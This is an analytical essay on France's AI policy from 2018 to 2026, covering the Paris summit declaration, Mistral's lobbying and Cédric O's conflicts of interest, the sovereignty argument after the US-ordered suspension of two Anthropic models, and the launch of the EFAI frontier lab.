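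On 11 February Macron told the heads of state that it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, that the world had to build trust, and that international governance mattered, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*. He again favoured cutting red tape but said that trustworthy AI needed regulation, DW reported. He also called for fair access to AI for the whole planet and rejected "any subjugation" (The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025)). The same report mentions the dangers of cyberattacks, false information and threats to privacy. Dangers were thus back on the second day, largely the same ones Macron had talked about in 2018.

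### The statement and the two refusals

The final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civil uses of AI. Its priorities include wider access, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, and sustainability. It also announces a platform for public interest AI with nine founding countries and, with the International Energy Agency, an observatory of AI's energy use.

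Safety has its own short paragraph, the fifth of six. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk they promise to keep addressing is that to "information integrity". They do not mention the International AI Safety Report. They also leave out catastrophic harm, loss of control and frontier models, which all appeared in a text France had signed fifteen months earlier.

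Fifty-seven countries signed, including China and India. (The published list has Estonia twice, but it is counted once here.) The European Commission, the African Union Commission, the company Hugging Face, and several research bodies and associations also signed. The United States and the United Kingdom refused.

Britain objected to omissions in the statement, saying it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. A minister repeated these reasons in a letter that July and pointed out that Britain had signed other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

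The American government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The United States may have objected that the text was too cautious, whereas the British government thought it didn't say enough about security.

### A lost chance or a correction?

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the Paris summit as a significant change in policymaking, which had previously focused on safety. Stuart Russell, who was on the programme of Macron's 2018 conference, said before the summit that France seemed to want to charge ahead without putting any obligations on companies. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns against existential risk, compared the event to a French industry fair. Bengio supported the aim of spreading AI's benefits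 to poorer countries, but argued that losing control of AI could be severe enough to justify precautions even before scientists agreed on how likely it was.

The defenders begin with the faults of the Bletchley summit. Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at Hugging Face, said that existential risk had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on now. Pouget added that many governments fear missing out on AI more than they fear AI itself, and have reason to suspect rules that would leave its development to a few American companies. A 2023 American order, for example, required providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The French AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors.

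Pouget still thought France needed a policy on severe risks. He warned that simply denying these risks, or going back on earlier commitments, would antagonise allies, and he advised France to offer a positive account of how to deal with the dangers it did recognise. The energy observatory and the foundation were a start, but on bias and jobs the statement offered general principles and a network of observatories.

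The critics are right that France could have pursued both safety and action. At Seoul, the companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the time of the French summit. In Paris, governments could have taken action in Bouverot's sense by comparing those frameworks and naming the companies that had not published one. This would not have required a new pledge or taken time from energy or work.

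### INESIA and New Delhi

France did keep some technical work on safety. About a week before the summit it announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which Neuillé describes as France's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had already set up. INESIA is a network of existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, and has no legal structure of its own.

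INESIA fits what Bouverot had said in July 2024, when she named testing as work France wanted to continue. She compared testing a model to testing a medicine, which doctors may use without fully understanding how it works if trials show that it does what they want. She expected countries to keep their national security tests private but wanted other tests published, such as those of privacy risks or of a model's ability in a given language. INESIA gave France a place to do the kind of evaluation its 2018 strategy had not provided for. That matters more than a missing word in a speech, though evaluation alone cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

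At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Macron spoke openly of independence. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", meaning it was not inevitable. He said India had chosen small models that run on a smartphone and Europe had chosen "sovereign and scaled" ones such as Mistral's, but "both chose independence". He added that no country had to serve only as a market where foreign companies sell their models and take citizens' data. He still welcomed cooperation with American developers, provided there was mutual respect.

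He used the word "safe" more freely than he had in his speech to investors a year before. He said Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation" but was a safe space for innovation and investment, and that "safe spaces win in the long run". He also applied the word to children. France was moving to ban social networks for those under 15, and would make protecting children from AI and digital abuse a priority of its G7 presidency.

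## Why the message changed: Mistral, advisers and the sovereignty argument

There are three common explanations for the French line after 2023. The first is that Mistral, helped by a former minister, won the government over. The second is that officials had come to fear depending on American and Chinese AI. The third is that officials had held these views for years and Mistral only gave them a company to defend. All three could be partly true, but they predict different things. If Mistral was decisive, the French position should have moved in its favour after spring 2023. If fear of dependence was decisive, France should have turned down foreign money and technology when it could. If officials had not changed their minds, they should have been making the same statements before Mistral existed.

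### Mistral and Cédric O

Arthur Mensch, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. The American venture capital firm Lightspeed led its first funding round. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also took part, so the state had a small financial interest in the company almost from the start.

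Cédric O was Mistral's closest link to the government. *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the Assemblée nationale's record of a hearing at which he testified, sets out his career. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, and was then digital minister until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. French newspapers reported that Nopeunteo had paid less than €200 for shares worth about €23 million by December 2023. Founders usually pay next to nothing for their shares, so the price isn't suspicious in itself. But O had a lot to lose if the AI Act hurt Mistral, and he warned in autumn 2023 that it could kill the company.

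French ministers who want to do private work within three years of leaving office need clearance from the HATVP, the authority that oversees the ethics of public officials. The HATVP first ruled on O's plans in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022). Its usual condition is that a former minister must not lobby former colleagues still in government or the departments he ran. In November 2022 it opposed O's appointment to the board of Atos, a large French IT company. Mistral did not exist while O was in office, so he could not have favoured it as a minister, which is the main abuse these rules aim to prevent.

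Rules on lobbying by former ministers are less useful when the government invites one back as an adviser. In September 2023 Cédric O joined the government's expert committee on AI, where he could give his opinion without lobbying. Two months later, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) described him as the leader of Mistral's lobbying. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, publicly told O that former office-holders should stay out of politics on the subjects they had handled in office. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly, whose 2013 report was Villani's source for the word "cybercolonies", accused the government of a conflict of interest.

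O has maintained that he kept to the authority's conditions. He also defended his position on its merits, helping to organise a June 2023 open letter in which more than 150 European executives argued that the Parliament's text would damage competitiveness and technological sovereignty without dealing with the real problems. A year later, the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The issue came up again when the National Assembly's law committee questioned the authority's prospective president. A member said that some of the authority's decisions could seem too permissive, and cited a former digital minister who had become a shareholder (Assemblée nationale).

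In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council, during most of which O was still digital minister, produced a draft with binding duties for general-purpose AI. A year later O was attacking such duties on behalf of a company he partly owned, and his successor was calling the Parliament's version excessive. This change is the best evidence for company influence. O could fairly reply that ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and that the Parliament had gone much further than the French draft.

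Italy's signature on the non-paper is harder to explain by lobbying. Germany had Aleph Alpha to protect, but Italy had no company of similar standing and still opposed binding rules for foundation models. The record shows that O and Mensch had access, a strong motive and convenient timing, but no evidence has come out that either of them asked a minister for the non-paper.

### Mensch's case against regulating models

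Mensch accepted some regulation. In the post that Willison copied on 16 November 2023, he wanted society to keep banning malicious software and strengthening its networks against it. He saw no case for special rules for language models, because "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

The non-paper made the same distinction between a technology and its uses two days later. The governments did not necessarily take the idea from Mistral, since French negotiators had already opposed the rules on 10 November and the Commission had built its original 2021 proposal around uses.

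Mensch's remark about behaviour is the weakest part of his case because it is an empirical claim. Whether a model's behaviour justifies special rules depends on what the model can do, and somebody has to test it to find out, which the Parliament wanted to require. Mensch's remedy also works better for some dangers than for others. Companies can repair their networks within days of learning about new malware, but a country cannot protect its population against a new pathogen nearly as quickly.

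### The committee of 2023–24

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the AI committee in September 2023, with Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion as chairs. Its members included O (according to his Prairie Institute biography), Mensch, Yann LeCun of Meta, Joëlle Barral of Google and Luc Julia of Renault, as well as public researchers and a trade unionist. Companies that the AI Act would regulate were thus advising the government while it negotiated the Act. Meta and Google might well have shared Mistral's dislike of rules for models, but unlike Mistral, they had no reason to want France to be independent of American technology.

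In March 2024 the committee recommended spending about €5 billion a year on AI for five years. It wanted France to "dedramatise" the technology without idealising it, and expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in growth. It devoted far more of its report to jobs, data and computing power than to catastrophic risk, but it did propose a world AI organisation to evaluate systems, an idea close to Macron's "IPCC for AI" of 2018.

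The report came too late to be evidence of influence, since the government had circulated the non-paper four months earlier. Its lack of alarm about catastrophe was not new either, as Villani had dismissed existential threats in a sentence six years before. Borne also chose the members, so the committee's views may reflect what the government already thought at least as much as what the companies taught it.

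### The argument for sovereignty

The French AI and Digital Council gave the fullest official version of the sovereignty argument in June 2026. The government had set up this advisory body the year before, with Bouverot as a co-chair. On 12 June the American company Anthropic suspended its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on orders from the US government, and the Council responded within three days.

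The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that companies and public administrations are preparing to rely on AI for so much of their work that losing it would soon be like losing any other basic service. Foreign suppliers, or their governments, can cut it off. Adobe stopped serving Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. Data centres on French soil would not prevent this if the service running in them was American. The Council concluded that Europe must develop its own frontier models, rather than only build applications on other people's, and must have enough computing power to do so.

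The first half of this argument is convincing, and the events of June 2026 made it more so, but the conclusion does not quite follow. A hospital or ministry can also protect itself by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, because nobody can switch off the copy from abroad. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which raises other worries, and the hospital would depend on the developer to keep publishing new ones. Still, downloading a model would cost much less than training a frontier model, and it would deal with the most urgent danger, a sudden loss of service.

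Owning the model also leaves other dependencies in place. Mistral has borrowed money to buy Nvidia's chips (The Next Web, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*), and its co-founder Lacroix told Fortune (2026) that it was a bit too early for the company to think about designing a chip. Relying on imported chips is less dangerous than renting a model, because chips already in a French data centre would keep working after an export ban, but Mistral would not be able to buy the next generation. A 2026 National Assembly question to the economy minister listed talent, electricity, supercomputers, chips and models among the things France must master to be sovereign (Assemblée nationale). Officials rarely explain how much of that list would be enough for sovereignty.

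### Microsoft's money and the €109 billion

Mistral's partnership with Microsoft is hard to explain if fear of dependence governed French policy. Mistral announced it on 26 February 2024, less than four weeks after France had accepted the AI Act. Microsoft would sell Mistral's new model, Mistral Large, through its Azure cloud service and invest €15 million, convertible into shares. Mistral did not publish the model's weights. The deal infuriated members of the European Parliament who had heard for months that strict rules would leave Europe to large American companies.

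Mensch answered that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models. Microsoft's investment was tiny for a company that investors had just valued at about €2 billion, so it did not give Microsoft control. Microsoft did become an intermediary between Mistral and some of its customers. That is a weakness by the standard of the sovereignty argument, although Mistral could sell elsewhere and needed customers to survive. The French government did not stop the deal.

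The second decision concerns the investments that Macron announced before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Decoder describes the €109 billion as money that companies had committed to AI development. Much of it was foreign. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus and the Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion, which together make up 46 to 64 per cent of the total. Amazon was to add about €6 billion.

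France can keep control of a data centre funded by an Emirati investor, because the investor cannot move the building abroad and French law applies inside it. Who uses the machines matters more. The French AI and Digital Council warned that if the computing power went mainly to American technology companies, they would capture the value and the investment would not solve the data sovereignty problem. In his 2025 speech, Macron had presented the €109 billion as a French success without setting any condition on who would use the computing power.

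France thus acted as if sovereignty meant having a French contender and data centres in France. It did not insist on French or European ownership. The fear of dependence was probably sincere, but it did not stop France from attracting capital.

### What officials said before Mistral

Most of the later message predates Mistral. Macron wanted AI "champions" in March 2018, and Villani warned of dependence on American companies the same month. In June 2020 Le Maire, the French economy minister, and his German counterpart launched Gaia-X, a project to make Europe less dependent on American cloud providers. Le Maire was also the one who said in 2023 that Europe should invest before regulating.

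In May 2021, when O was a minister, he and Le Maire presented a "trusted cloud" policy. It allowed French companies to sell Microsoft's and Google's software under licence to public bodies, provided that the companies were in European hands and kept the data out of reach of American law. This was a fairly modest kind of sovereignty, because it protected the data but left customers dependent on an American company for updates. In 2026, officials wanted Europe to have the technology itself.

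The Institut Thomas More (2025), a French think tank, dates the changes differently. It says Macron began as strongly pro-business, made European regulation the centre of his message from 2018, and then became confused, making spectacular announcements that did not always produce results while digital dependence grew. The institute is right that he once presented regulation as a source of European power. But it overstates how sharp the 2018 turn was, because his strategy that year combined regulation with research money, champions and dinners for American executives.

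The dates therefore suggest that most of the message stayed the same, including the fear of dependence, the wish for champions and the lack of interest in existential risk. Sovereignty, however, became more important. The strategy's coordinator had placed it among the less central aims in 2019, and by the end of 2025 Macron was giving whole speeches about it. Opposition to binding rules for general-purpose models does look new, and Mistral's influence is most plausible there. The arrival of ChatGPT may have been just as important, because it turned a technical article of the draft law into a dispute about a very large industry in which France now had a company.

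### From Berlin to the June 2026 suspension

On 18 November 2025, Macron told the European Summit on Digital Sovereignty in Berlin that Europe did not want to be the client of American or Chinese companies. He called this "a refusal of being a vassal" and asked for a stronger "European preference" (Daily Sabah (2025)). At the Paris summit nine months earlier, he had only encouraged companies to buy European.

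The suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 gave him a much better example than any he had used before. The United States had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. According to The Next Web, the company had no practical way to separate users by nationality on a shared cloud, so it switched the models off for everybody. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that "France must have its own tools" (ARY News, *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*) and announced another €655 million for AI (Maddyness).

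Macron also looked for a quicker solution. At the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, he discussed with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI how to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)). This was sensible, since Europe had no equivalent, but it also shows how far the available technology lagged behind the speeches. Mistral was worth more than €21 billion when it presented its Large 4 model in October, but the model's preliminary results were still below those of the best American systems, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026).

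Two days after the talks in Évian, Macron gave his speech for the tenth VivaTech fair at a reception at the Élysée, because the G7 had left him no time to speak at the fair itself. Fabrion (2026), in *VivaTech*, reports that he again called for a European preference and told his audience of entrepreneurs and investors, "The world is accelerating, so you must accelerate even faster!" Lellouche (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*, adds that he wanted Europeans to support open-source software. Szczepanski (2026), in *Fable 5*, was unimpressed by the new urgency and wrote that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked the technological results that would make it independent.

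Officials mentioned the dangers of AI that week. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, told VivaTech that "worry is good", but cautioned against being guided by fear (Davies (2026), in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). The French AI and Digital Council was far more hostile to the subject. It attributed talk of catastrophic and existential risk, which had been central at Bletchley, to large technology companies' strategy to keep the most advanced models for themselves.

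The Council had some reason to be suspicious of warnings about open models, because companies with closed models benefit if governments restrict open ones. But commercial interest is a poor explanation of where the worry came from. Geoffrey Hinton, whom the Council itself cites as a critic of open-weight models, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The Council also described losing access to advanced cybersecurity models such as Mythos as a first-order vulnerability. If a model is so good at finding weaknesses in software that a country is exposed without it, the same model would be dangerous in an attacker's hands. Yet the Council treated that power mainly as a reason to own such a model, and hardly as a reason for caution. On everyday harms it was closer to Villani, and it defended open models partly because independent experts can audit them for bias.

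### EFAI

Europe was already preparing its answer to the suspension. France, Germany and the Commission had announced a joint frontier AI laboratory in November 2025 and planned to launch it in late March 2026, according to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026). They launched it on 2 December at the Tech Creators Summit in Paris, which Macron chaired with the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had joined by then.

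The European Future AI Initiative, or EFAI, is to be a non-profit laboratory for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. In the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), its founders put the starting budget at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The two partners named are Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and AMD, an American chip company, so the flagship project of European sovereignty has an American supplier among its founders.

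The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, while Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 in a single data centre in 2024. EFAI could do important research with its share, especially if it finds methods that need less computing power, but it could not train models on the scale of the American companies. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).

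The founders cited Europe's industrial competitiveness, scientific leadership and democratic resilience as reasons for EFAI, but not safety. Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) reported early research priorities that included AI agents, robotics and models that simulate the physical world, but again not safety. Autonomous agents are among the systems that safety researchers worry about most, so a public laboratory with no duty to make a profit would be a natural place to study how to control them.

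At the close of the conference, Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate and wanted to win the race with the United States and China. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, agreed to develop computing capacity in Europe. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists the industrial projects and uses the word "safety" to refer to simulations for cars. Macron did warn about one harm from AI, telling companies not to replace their junior employees with language models (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026)).
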